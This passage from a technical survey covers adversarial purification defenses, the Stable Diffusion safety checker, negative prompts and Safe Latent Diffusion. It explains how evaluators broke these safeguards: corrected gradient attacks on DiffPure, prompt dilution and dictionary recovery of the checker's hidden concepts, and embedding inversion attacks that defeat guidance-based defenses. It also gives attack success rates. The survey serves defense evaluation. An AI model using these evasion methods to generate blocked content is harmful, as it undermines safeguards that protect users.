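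Online purification needs 110 forward and backward passes for each image. Its reported accuracy under attack, 51.02%, came from a one-step attack on the underlying classifier. In the original tests, one-step attacks often did better than many-step ones, a well-known sign of a faulty evaluation. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over the intermediate images that the purification produces, which pushed the whole sequence toward a wrong label. This attack reduced accuracy to 3.7% after 1,000 steps. The original tests of ADP used BPDA, although the real gradient could be computed. Croce and colleagues computed it, averaging over 200 random runs at each step, and reduced accuracy to 33.7% in ten steps.

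Another mistake came from a default setting in AutoAttack, the standard automated attack tool. When AutoAttack fails to fool a classifier, it returns the original image unaltered. SODEF's creators had used it to attack the underlying classifier and then fed the resulting images to the full defense. Since that classifier was fairly robust, most of those images were unaltered. In the retest, the defense's accuracy was 60.9% with this procedure and 52.2% when the images with the highest loss were transferred, whether or not they had fooled the classifier. The same default probably explains why two other papers found AutoAttack weaker than simpler attacks.

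Anti-adversary changes each input to make the classifier more confident of the label it already predicts, so it could not have worked even in principle. If an attacked photo of an otter is classified as "beaver", the defense makes the classifier more confident of "beaver". The label almost never changes, but the high confidence flattens the loss, which gives attacks that rely on the loss little signal. Croce and colleagues used a black-box attack that needs only the predicted label, and it got the same 66.6% with and without the defense.

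Croce and colleagues recommend that evaluators first attack the underlying classifier, then transfer those attacks to the full defense, including failed attempts that reached a high loss. Evaluators should then use black-box attacks to check that the defense is more robust than the classifier alone. White-box attacks should go through the whole defense, use several approximations if the gradient fails, and either average over the randomness or fix it. An attack designed for the defense should do better than one that ignores it, but it did not in the papers on AID-Purifier and natural supervision. Croce and colleagues still consider test-time defenses promising, but want researchers to report any gain alongside the computation it requires.

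### Purification with diffusion models

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a stronger purifier called DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model. It first adds noise to the attacked image $x_a$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, $t^*$ sets how much is added, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 toward 0 as $t^*$ rises. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, the image is scaled by about 0.95 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, ten times the attacker's largest change of 0.031. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

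Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much destroys the otter along with it. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images, $p_t$ and $q_t$, never move further apart as noise is added:

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)}{\partial t} \le 0$$

$D_{KL}$ measures the difference between two distributions. Another result gives an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. That limit only grows with $t^*$, so it describes the damage done by the noise and doesn't prove that purification removes the attack.

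Supporters of the method make a stronger claim, that purification returns an image to the distribution of natural images. With a perfect denoising network, the probability of getting the purified image $\hat{x}_0$ from the input $x$ would be

$$\Pr(\hat{x}_0 \mid x) \propto p(\hat{x}_0)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha(t^*)\,\|\hat{x}_0 - x\|_2^2}{2\,(1-\alpha(t^*))}\right),$$

where $p$ is the density of natural images. Likely outputs would be both natural and close to the input. An adversarial image is supposed to be unnatural, so it should rarely survive.

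DiffPure classified 70.64% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack at the 8/255 bound, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design without extra training data. Nie and colleagues tried to run an adaptive attack, but memory was a problem because the usual way of computing a gradient stores every intermediate result, and DiffPure takes about 100 denoising steps. They instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and stores almost nothing, but is accurate only when the numerical errors are small.

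### DiffBreak's argument against purification

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, reject the claim about natural images. Their argument is that the denoising network is itself a neural network, so an attacker can manipulate it too. Write $\hat{x}_{t^*:0}$ for the whole sequence of images from the noisiest to the purified one. The attacker wants a high value of

$$Q(x) = \int \Pr(\text{wrong label} \mid \hat{x}_0)\; p(\hat{x}_{t^*:0} \mid x)\; d\hat{x}_{t^*:0}.$$

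The first factor depends only on the purified image, and the attacker's input $x$ appears only in the second, the probability that denoising follows a particular path. A better attack must therefore make the paths that end in misclassified images more likely. An ordinary gradient attack does this automatically if it computes the gradient through the whole purifier and averages over enough random runs.

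The attacker changes only the image, not the denoising network's weights, although the theorem's notation writes the attack as a change to those weights. The same reasoning would apply to any random cleaning step with smooth gradients. This reasoning shows what the attacker can target but not how far an image change of 8/255 can shift the outcome, so the case against DiffPure depends on the experiments.

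### Errors in the earlier gradients

Other researchers had already replaced the adjoint method with checkpointing. This technique saves only the image at each denoising step and recomputes one step at a time while working backward, so it gives exact gradients at the cost of extra time. Kassis and colleagues found mistakes in these implementations too:

- Earlier attacks usually averaged over 10 to 20 random runs, but the gradient kept getting noticeably steadier up to about 64.
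- A common software library rounded the time of each step differently from the checkpointing code. Over DiffPure's 100 steps, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself.
- Guided purifiers use the original image to steer every denoising step. Earlier tests ignored this route from the image to the answer, and in one experiment the resulting error was more than 10,000 times the size of the correct gradient.
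- An attack called DiffHammer computed its images with small time steps but its gradients with larger ones.

They also found slight differences between supposedly identical runs on the graphics processor, but these had a tiny effect.

When each final image was purified once, as in the original test, the corrected gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 70.64% to 48.05%. Earlier attacks had already reduced it to similar levels. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) reached 48.28% with an approximate gradient that uses fewer denoising steps, and *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) reported 46.88%.

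The correction mattered more for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that builds a new image from pure noise. It uses the input only as a guide, so the original attack had almost no meaningful gradient to follow. Its reported accuracy was 92.67%. When Kassis and colleagues included the missing gradients and took a majority vote over 128 purified copies, the accuracy was 25.78%.

### How many tries the attacker gets

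DiffPure is random, so the same attacked image may be misclassified on one run and not on the next. Kassis and colleagues therefore also used a stricter score. They purified the image ten times at each of up to 100 attack steps and counted the attack as successful as soon as any copy was misclassified. On 256 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy by this measure was 17.19% for DiffPure and 7.03% for GDMP, a guided purifier.

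They also proposed improving the defense by purifying each image several times and returning the most common label. Suppose each purified copy of an attacked otter photo has an independent 20% chance of being labeled "beaver". If the defense purifies the image only once per try, an attacker with ten tries succeeds at least once about 89% of the time. But if the defense votes over ten copies, "beaver" wins more than half the votes less than 1% of the time. In the experiments, voting over ten copies raised accuracy to 39.45% for DiffPure and 16.8% for GDMP. The DiffPure result is still far below the 65.24% for adversarial training.

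Most of the remaining accuracy disappeared when Kassis and colleagues dropped the limit on changes to individual pixels and used a measure of visual similarity instead. Their low-frequency attack changes neighboring pixels together, which makes the changes harder for DiffPure's added noise to hide. Even with majority voting, DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. Combining it with an adversarially trained classifier didn't help, and accuracy was 0.78%.

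Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, object to counting an attack as successful at the first random failure, because this can make the attack look more effective than it is. They instead purify the final attacked image 50 times and combine the predictions. When they applied this method to images made with DiffAttack's code, accuracy was 61.57%, compared with 46.88% in the original paper. Their score better describes how reliably a given image fools the system, but counting the first failure is still right for a spam filter that lets people resubmit the same picture indefinitely.

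The two teams nevertheless report similar accuracies for DiffPure. Du and colleagues measured 42.75% on 510 images with exact gradients, and Kassis and colleagues found 39.45% with majority voting on a larger classifier. Du and colleagues also found that attacks were much stronger with exact gradients than with BPDA. In otherwise similar attacks on DiffPure, accuracy was 86.08% with BPDA and 41.76% with exact gradients. An older purifier that takes 1,500 steps had a reported accuracy of 54.90% under BPDA, and a slightly modified version of it scored 6.08% with exact gradients.

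Researchers who propose new purifiers now know about these problems, but their tests still vary. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) includes results from AutoAttack with full gradients, on the grounds that the ordinary version tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defenses. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) approximates gradients with BPDA because exact ones take too much computation, so its results under adaptive attack may be too optimistic. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which covers screen images given to AI agents, uses exact gradients for its diffusion purifiers and checks whether the attack has run long enough. Continuing the attack on 20 web pages lowered accuracy by a further 15 points for one purifier and 2.5 points for another.

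### What carries over to image generators

An image generator has no correct label, so a tester has to rely on a detector to decide whether a picture contains something forbidden.

The attacker also doesn't need to keep changes small. Diffusion purification depends on the noise being much larger than the attack, and on there being a clean original to recover. A prompt that describes an otter without naming it has no harmless original to recover, and a cleaned-up version would still request an otter. The low-frequency results suggest that even modestly loosening the attacker's limits can defeat a purifier.

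Majority voting has no direct equivalent for generators, since a generator can't return the majority of ten pictures. A developer could generate several pictures and refuse the request if most of them trigger a detector, but this would take several times the compute. An attacker who can keep trying new seeds also needs only one picture to get through, so the stricter count that Kassis and colleagues use is closer to what a generator with unlimited retries faces.

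The attack technique carries over more easily. Safeguards that steer an image during denoising run within a long computation like DiffPure's, and an attacker with the weights can use checkpointing to compute gradients through all of it. A test that omits the gradient through the safety guidance could be as misleading as the early tests of guided purifiers. Croce and colleagues' comparison with the undefended model is also useful for input-dependent defenses such as SAFREE, because it separates the defense's effect from what the model would have refused or failed to draw anyway.

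## The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion's public release in August 2022 included a safety checker, which filters finished images. The checker needs one pass through an image encoder and 20 comparisons, far less computation than the purifiers described above. Its developers did not document it, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reconstructed it from the public code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. They found that it checked only for sexual content, sometimes blocked harmless pictures, and was easy to evade.

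### How the filter decides

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes from CLIP, which also has an image encoder. OpenAI trained the two together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. The safety checker runs the finished image through the image encoder and gets an embedding $x$ of 768 numbers. It then compares $x$ with 17 stored vectors $c_1, \dots, c_{17}$, which the developers had made by running words for forbidden concepts through the text encoder. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

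$$\cos(x, c_i) = \frac{x \cdot c_i}{\|x\|\,\|c_i\|}$$

Each concept has its own threshold $\tau_i$, between 0.18 and 0.22. These values look low on a scale that ends at 1, but CLIP rarely gives a picture and a text a high score even when they match. The filter returns a black image if, for any of the 17 concepts,

$$\cos(x, c_i) > \tau_i - a .$$

The adjustment $a$ is normally 0. The filter also compares the image with three further vectors, all for depictions of children. If the image matches one of them, $a$ becomes 0.01, which makes the filter stricter but does not block the image by itself. *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) reprints the code for this adjustment.

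Suppose a developer uses the same design to block otters, with vectors of three numbers. The stored vector for "otter" is (1, 2, 2), its threshold is 0.20, and the image's embedding is (5, −1, 0). The dot product is 5 − 2 + 0 = 3, and the vectors' lengths are 3 and about 5.10. The cosine is therefore 3 / (3 × 5.10) ≈ 0.196, which is below the threshold, so the image passes. If the developer adds a special vector for "pup", (2, 1, 2), also with a threshold of 0.20, its cosine with the image is about 0.59. This exceeds the "pup" threshold, so the otter threshold drops to 0.19 and the filter blocks the image.

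### One score for a whole picture

When a picture shows an otter in a crowded market, its embedding has to represent the stalls, shoppers and awnings as well as the otter. As a rough model, suppose that an otter alone scores 0.30 against the otter vector, and that CLIP embeds a picture of $n$ unrelated things, including the otter, as the sum of $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length. The score is then $0.30/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.21 for two things and 0.17 for three. With a threshold of 0.20, the otter gets past the filter once the picture contains three things.

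CLIP doesn't combine objects this neatly, but Rando and colleagues found the same effect in practice and called it prompt dilution. They added unrelated details to a request, and one such prompt got explicit images past the filter about half the time. An attacker doesn't need to know the 17 concepts to use this method. They suggested checking parts of each image separately, retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight, or filtering the prompt as well.

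The single score also causes false alarms, because an image can be close to a concept for reasons unrelated to its content. The filter blocked 8 of 15 images from one harmless prompt that named a well-known politician. When the researchers replaced the name with that of another famous person, or with "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. CLIP apparently places pictures of that politician near one of the forbidden concepts. Fifteen images are too few to estimate a rate, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Boykis could not tell which concept a blocked but harmless picture of dolphins had matched, because the user sees only a black square and a general warning.

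### Recovering the hidden concepts

The release contained the 17 vectors but not the words they encoded. Rando and colleagues recovered the words with a dictionary attack, the method that password thieves use on a stolen list of scrambled passwords. They ran the 10,000 most common English words, along with lists of swear words, body parts and popular Reddit forums, through the same CLIP text encoder and looked for outputs that had a cosine similarity of 1 with a stored vector. A run took about a minute on one graphics processor.

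They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, and their best guesses for the other two had cosine similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. They also recovered two of the three special concepts. After the paper came out, someone pointed them to a plain list of the concepts in a little-known public repository, which confirmed the results and supplied the missing words.

The secret was easy to recover because it had low entropy, meaning there were few plausible values to try. A value picked uniformly at random from $N$ possibilities has $\log_2 N$ bits of entropy. One of 10,000 common words has about 13 bits and a pair of them has about 27, compared with 128 for a typical encryption key. At 10,000 guesses a minute, an attacker could try every word in a minute and every pair in a week, but trying every 128-bit key would take more than $10^{28}$ years. A better scrambling method would not have helped much,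 since the attacker can scramble each guess the same way and compare the results.

CLIP made the search even easier because it gives similar phrases similar vectors. Rando and colleagues worked out some two-word concepts from the high scores of the individual words. With a cryptographic hash, similar inputs give unrelated outputs, so a near miss would have looked like any other wrong guess.

An attacker didn't need the words for the 17 concepts, because anyone with the release had the vectors and thresholds and could compute an image's score and try to lower it. Hiding the words mainly affected developers who wanted to know what the filter covered. All 17 concepts were sexual, which explained why violent and gory images had passed without any attempt to evade the filter.

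### The argument over secrecy

The maintainers gave two reasons for hiding the concepts. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a contribution to the model's page, natolambert wrote that the aim was to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The Stable Diffusion team and the researchers who had added the model to the software of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. They also acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect.

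Rando and colleagues agreed that exposure was a valid concern but thought secrecy did more harm. A developer building an app for children could not find out that the filter ignored violence, so had no reason to add another filter. Outsiders could not easily help improve it. A hidden list could also conceal censorship, a criticism they also made of closed systems such as OpenAI's DALL·E. They recommended that developers document their safeguards, keep a public list of known failures, and name a contact for people who find new ones. They also favored releasing models in stages. Stability AI had published the model for everyone 12 days after announcing a limited release for researchers, and had added the filter only three days before the public release.

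The first reason for secrecy largely no longer applies because the words have been recovered. The second allowed much more openness than the maintainers offered. Without printing any explicit words, they could have said that the filter covered sexual content but not violence. In the discussion of natolambert's change, one user asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detected besides nudity.

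### A filter that the user can leave out

The safety checker is a separate program that runs after the image is complete. The image generator works equally well without it, so users who run the model on their own machines can remove the filter. Boykis noted in 2022 that the model people could download and run themselves had no filter, while the version in Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library, did. In *Lesson 9 official topic*, a thread on the fast.ai course forum, a participant pointed out that a new release of Diffusers had made the filter easier to turn off. The participant asked readers not to do this in anything open to the public, partly because it might breach the model's license.

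Some later software no longer includes the checker by default. According to *SDXL Safety Checker*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, the Diffusers version of the newer model SDXL comes without it, and users who want it have to add it themselves.

Someone who runs the model at home can therefore evade the checker without any skill, so the success rates of clever prompts don't matter in that case. The checker can still protect people who don't want to see explicit images by accident. It also matters on a website, where the operator runs the filter and visitors can't remove it. The measurements below apply to the website case.

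### How well the checker works

*SafeGuider* includes the checker in its comparison, testing it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with existing collections of attack prompts. The last column gives the reduction in harmful content, measured by NudeNet for sexual content and Q16 for everything else.

| Prompt collection | Content | Attack success | Harmful content removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| META | Sexual | 64.50% | 78.37% |
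| MMA-Diffusion | Sexual | 53.09% | 54.63% |
| I2P | Sexual | 40.28% | 81.00% |
| SneakyPrompt | Sexual | 35.50% | 77.35% |
| P4D | Sexual | 28.75% | 78.71% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Sexual | 7.37% | 73.42% |
| META | Other | 49.27% | 0.00% |
| I2P | Other | 20.87% | 15.75% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Other | 93.64% | 0.00% |

The two Ring-A-Bell rows show the gap in coverage most clearly. The attack succeeded 7% of the time with sexual content and 94% of the time with other content, where the checker removed nothing.

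The 20.87% for I2P's other prompts probably counts harmful images, in which case most of these prompts produced none even without a filter. *SafeGuider* defines success against a filter as getting past it, but by that definition the checker would have blocked 79% of these prompts, which is hard to reconcile with a 15.75% reduction in harmful content.

On ordinary captions, the checker let through 97.68% of images from one collection and 99.43% from another. The prompt classifier GuardT2I did much worse, allowing 27% and 52%. The supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), however, cites a high false positive rate as the reason for not using the checker as a measuring tool. These findings can both be right, because captions of everyday photographs contain little that resembles the forbidden concepts.

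*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested the checker on human-labeled images, and only on sexual content. It used the F1 score, which is high only if a filter both catches most unsafe images and raises few false alarms. The checker scored 0.833 on real images from the web but 0.727 on AI-generated ones. Overall, it did better than the three other small classifiers that cover sexual content and somewhat worse than GPT-4V, a large model that can interpret images. Among the AI-generated images that the checker and two similar classifiers missed, many showed nudity in an artistic style or combined several pictures in a grid.

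The checker does worse when the task is broader. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labeled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. The checker's labels matched theirs on 59.0% of the images, compared with 89.2% for a tool called Moderation API. These rates depend on the mix of images, so 59.0% is not a general accuracy rate.

Filters also differ in which images they flag. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compares four of them on 7.94 million training images. The safety checker flagged 2.43%, LlavaGuard 1.21%, ShieldGemma 1.72% and LlamaGuard-3 12.76%. The checker passed 97.9% of the images that LlavaGuard classified as safe, but the other 2.1% make up about 85% of everything the checker flagged, so the two filters disagree on most of the images that either one would block.

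### Newer prompt and image filters

*JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) compared a wide range of filters on human-labeled prompts and images. The prompt test used 10,000 harmless prompts, 3,750 harmful ones and 2,000 attack prompts from MMA-Diffusion. The image test used 6,000 harmless and 5,439 harmful pictures from ten image generators. The paper lists the Stable Diffusion checker among the filters tested but gives no result for it.

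| Filter | Checks | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Prompt | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | Prompt | 83.5% | 14.6% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | Prompt | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples | Prompt | 76.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt | 90.8% | 54.8% |
| Q16 | Image | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| Multihead Detector | Image | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | Image | 4.0% | 0.3% |
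| GPT-4o | Image | 86.4% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, was by far the best at classifying images, but as a prompt filter it flagged more than half of the harmless requests. The benchmark's definition of harm includes disinformation, which some of the other filters were not designed to detect, and this partly explains their low scores.

The threshold matters as much as the choice of filter. The NSFW Text Classifier caught 83.5% of harmful prompts here, but Li and colleagues found that it caught only 11% to 46%, depending on the prompt set, when they set it to flag no more than 5% of harmless prompts. That limit is about a third of the false-positive rate in the table. Results for keyword lists vary even more. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a keyword filter clearly outperformed the others, but it was designed for that benchmark. The paper also found that an image filter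 good at detecting pornography was weaker on other risks.

Old prompt collections can be unreliable too. Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, a standard set of supposedly harmful prompts, and 36.3% turned out to be safe or irrelevant. A defense that blocks one of those prompts may not have prevented any harm.

The benchmark also tested a complete system, with GPT-4o-mini checking the prompt and Multihead Detector checking the image. The supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench* counts an attack as successful only if the prompt passes the first filter, the image passes the second, and a separate judge classifies the image as harmful. Against Stable Diffusion 1.5, an attack called DACA got past both filters 57% of the time but succeeded only 8.25% of the time, because its rewritten prompts usually produced harmless images. Across seven image generators, none of the five existing attacks exceeded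 a success rate of 8.25%.

Such a low figure could mean either that the filters are good or that the attacks were poorly suited to them. *Mirage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested image filters against an attacker who tried to evade them, with only black-box access and at most 50 tries per target. When the target was described in text, the attack got past the Stable Diffusion checker every time, past NudeNet 96% of the time, and past a third classifier 90% of the time. When the target was a reference image, the rates were 80%, 43.5% and 18.5%. Without the parts designed to evade filters, the same attack got past the Stable Diffusion checker in 43% of the text cases and 4.5% of the image cases. A test that used only this weaker version with reference images would have suggested that the checker stops more than 95% of attacks.

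## Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion against embedding inversion

The safety checker checks a picture only after the model has finished it, while negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) change the guidance at each denoising step to move the picture away from an unwanted concept. In 2023, Pham and colleagues attacked both defenses with textual inversion, a method invented for putting people's own pets and toys into generated pictures. The ordinary version failed, but a version that took the guidance into account made the model generate blocked objects about as often as it did with no defense.

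### Negative prompts

A negative prompt describes what the picture should not contain, and takes the place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_{\text{neg}} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, n) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, n)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the embedding of the negative prompt, while $c$ and $s$ still stand for the user's prompt and the guidance scale. Comparing this with the ordinary guided prediction $\tilde{\epsilon}$ shows what the replacement does:

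$$\tilde{\epsilon}_{\text{neg}} = \tilde{\epsilon} - (s-1)\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, n) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

The bracketed term points toward the unwanted concept, and the sampler moves $s-1$ times its length in the opposite direction. This factor is 6.5 at the common scale of 7.5 and 0 at a scale of 1, where the negative prompt has no effect.

In the earlier otter example, predictions of 0.20 with the empty prompt and 0.30 with the user's prompt gave a guided value of 0.95. Suppose a developer who wants no otters uses "otter" as the negative prompt, and the network predicts 0.28 for it. The guided value falls to 0.28 + 7.5 × 0.02 = 0.43.

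Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, point out a weakness in this formula. The distance between the guided prediction and the prediction for the unwanted concept is

$$\|\tilde{\epsilon}_{\text{neg}} - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, n)\| = s\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, n)\| .$$

If the user's prompt leads to the same prediction as "otter", the right side is zero and the sampler uses the prediction for "otter". The defense then steers toward the thing it should block, although without the usual amplification. Jain and colleagues call this guidance collapse. A prompt can cause it without mentioning otters, because it depends on the network's predictions and not on the words. They found that the gap between the two predictions during denoising was below 1.0 about 39% of the time for Ring-A-Bell's attack prompts, compared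 with 10% for harmless ones.

Their repair starts from the empty prompt again but keeps the negative prompt inside the bracket:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, n)\big]$$

In the example, this gives 0.35. If the two predictions coincide, the model generates the image it would have generated without a prompt. The repair, combined with a step that makes suspiciously close predictions coincide, reduced the success rate of replayed Ring-A-Bell prompts from 18–35% to about 2% or less.

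### How SLD decides what to correct

A negative prompt applies the same rule to every number in the block at every step. SLD varies its correction with the step and the prompt. The network makes three predictions, one for the user's prompt, one for the empty prompt and one for a text $S$ that lists what to avoid. The default list has 20 terms, including "hate", "violence", "nudity" and "theft". The guidance formula gains a safety term $\gamma_t$:

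$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) - \gamma_t\big]$$

$$\gamma_t = \mu_t \odot \big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big] + s_m \nu_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each number in the block gets its own weight from $\mu_t$:

$$\mu_t = \begin{cases} \min\big(1,\; s_S\,|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, S)|\big) & \text{where } \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, S) < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

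The threshold $\lambda$ determines which numbers SLD corrects, and the safety scale $s_S$ determines how quickly the weight reaches its ceiling of 1. (*Safe Latent Diffusion* prints a maximum where this formula has a minimum, but its text describes a ceiling.) The last part of $\gamma_t$ is momentum, a running average of earlier safety terms that starts at zero:

$$\nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1-\beta_m)\,\gamma_t$$

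Momentum strengthens the correction where SLD has been pushing in the same direction for several steps. SLD applies no correction during a warm-up period of $\delta$ steps, so that the overall composition can form, but momentum still builds up during this period.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* proposes four strengths. The table gives their settings and two of the paper's measurements. For the I2P prompts, the "flagged" column gives the share of generated images that a detector classified as inappropriate. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better.

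| Strength | Warm-up $\delta$ | Scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum $s_m$ | Averaging $\beta_m$ | Flagged | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SLD | – | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 9% | 18.76 |

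In the otter example, with "otter" as the safety text, the prediction for the user's prompt is 0.02 higher than the prediction for "otter". This difference is above the thresholds for Weak and Medium, so they leave the result at 0.95. It is below the threshold for Strong, where the weight would be 2,000 × 0.02 = 40 but is capped at 1. Ignoring momentum, the safety term is then 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08, and the result is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.08) = 0.35, the same as with Max.

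The repaired negative prompt gives the same result because, when every weight is 1 and there is no momentum, the empty-prompt predictions inside SLD's bracket cancel out and leave the formula that Jain and colleagues later proposed. An ordinary negative prompt differs from that formula only by adding the concept's pull back once, which accounts for the gap between 0.35 and 0.43. *Safe Latent Diffusion* notes that Max often changes pictures about as much as a negative prompt does. The weaker settings differ more, because they correct only some of the numbers and only after the warm-up.

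### Unsafe pictures that nobody requested

SLD was meant to keep Stable Diffusion from producing offensive images for people who had not asked for them, not to stop attackers. Stable Diffusion produced such images because its developers had trained it on largely unfiltered images from the web. One experiment combined the word "body" with the names of 50 countries and generated 100 images for each. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan the figure was over 75%. SLD's Strong setting reduced these figures to about 9% and 12%.

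I2P measures the same problem more broadly. It contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion, collected by searching a public gallery for 26 terms related to violence, nudity, drug use and similar subjects. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a list of forbidden words would have caught few of them. Yet when the researchers generated ten images for each prompt, Q16 and NudeNet flagged 39% of the images.

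Max reduced this to 9%, roughly the detectors' false-alarm rate, so the true rate may be lower still. A negative prompt with the same text reduced it to 18%, about the same as Medium's 19%. Only Strong and Max did clearly better than the negative prompt, though *Safe Latent Diffusion* concludes that negative prompts work less well than SLD. The paper also objects that a negative prompt offers less control over how much a picture changes, and that if a developer used the feature for safety, users could no longer use it to improve their pictures.

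The four strengths make sense because people disagree about what is inappropriate. The paper gives a professional artist and a four-year-old child as examples of different users. The weak setting removes superficial splashes of blood but may leave nudity in an oil painting. For applications involving children, the paper recommends stronger settings along with the safety checker.

These tests measure accidental output, using prompts written by people who did not know about SLD. They provide little evidence about someone who wants a blocked picture and can search for an embedding that produces it.

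### Textual inversion as a personalization method

In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) wanted to let people use image models to draw specific things, such as their own cat or a favorite toy. A written description rarely captures the pattern on a particular teapot, and retraining the model on a few photographs can make it worse at drawing other things. The researchers instead left the model unchanged and invented a new word for the object.

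Before a text encoder does anything else, it looks up a vector for each word or piece of a word. Textual inversion adds a made-up word, often written $S_*$, and searches for the vector $v$ that makes the model reproduce three to five example images. It repeatedly takes an example, adds random noise $\epsilon$, and asks the network to predict that noise from a sentence such as "A photo of $S_*$":

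$$v_* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(z_t, c(v)\big)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here $c(v)$ is the text embedding of the whole sentence when the made-up word has the vector $v$. The model's developers used the same loss to train the network, but textual inversion adjusts only $v$. The search took about two hours per concept. The user could then ask for "an oil painting of $S_*$" and get a painting of their own teapot.

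The learned vectors reproduced objects more faithfully than written descriptions, even descriptions of up to 30 words by people who had seen the objects. Textual inversion also captured artists' styles, but it was less good at exact shapes. A single vector reproduced a concept about as well as two or three vectors and was easier to combine with other words.

Using this kind of search to get around a defense is called an embedding inversion attack. The attacker supplies photographs of otters, for example, and the search finds a vector that produces images of otters, so the attacker doesn't have to think of a clever way to say "otter". The vector may not correspond to any word.

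### Ordinary inversion fails, and a changed search succeeds

Pham and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the model's weights, knows which defense it uses, can find example images (through an image search, for instance) and has a moderately large amount of computing power. They did not allow the attacker to change the weights, since such an attacker could simply retrain the model on the example images. Of the seven defenses they tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, five edit the model's weights, and the other two are negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD).

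Ordinary textual inversion worked against the weight-editing methods but failed against negative prompts and SLD. The formulas suggest that it failed because the search uses only the network's prediction for the prompt, not the guidance that the sampler applies afterward. The search therefore finds a vector that means "otter" as clearly as possible. The network's prediction for that vector will be close to its prediction for the word "otter", and the defense subtracts most of what the two have in common.

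Ordinary inversion was therefore a white-box attack but not an adaptive one.

To attack negative prompts, Pham and colleagues changed the search to look for a vector whose prediction, with the negative prompt applied, would match the prediction that ordinary guidance gives for the blocked concept. The vector has to produce an otter after the defense has pushed the picture away from otters, but it doesn't need to mean "otter" by itself.

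The attack on SLD used the same idea. Because of SLD's momentum, the safety term at each step depends on the terms at all earlier steps, and storing them all would have taken too much memory. The attack therefore approximated the safety term by calculating it at only some of the steps.

The main test used ten kinds of object. The defense blocked each object by name, and an image classifier labeled 500 generated pictures. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which the classifier's top prediction was the blocked object. "Name" means the prompt named the object, and "attack" means it used the learned vector.

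| Object | No defense, name | Negative prompt, name | Negative prompt, attack | SLD-Medium, name | SLD-Medium, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 6.4 | 4.0 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
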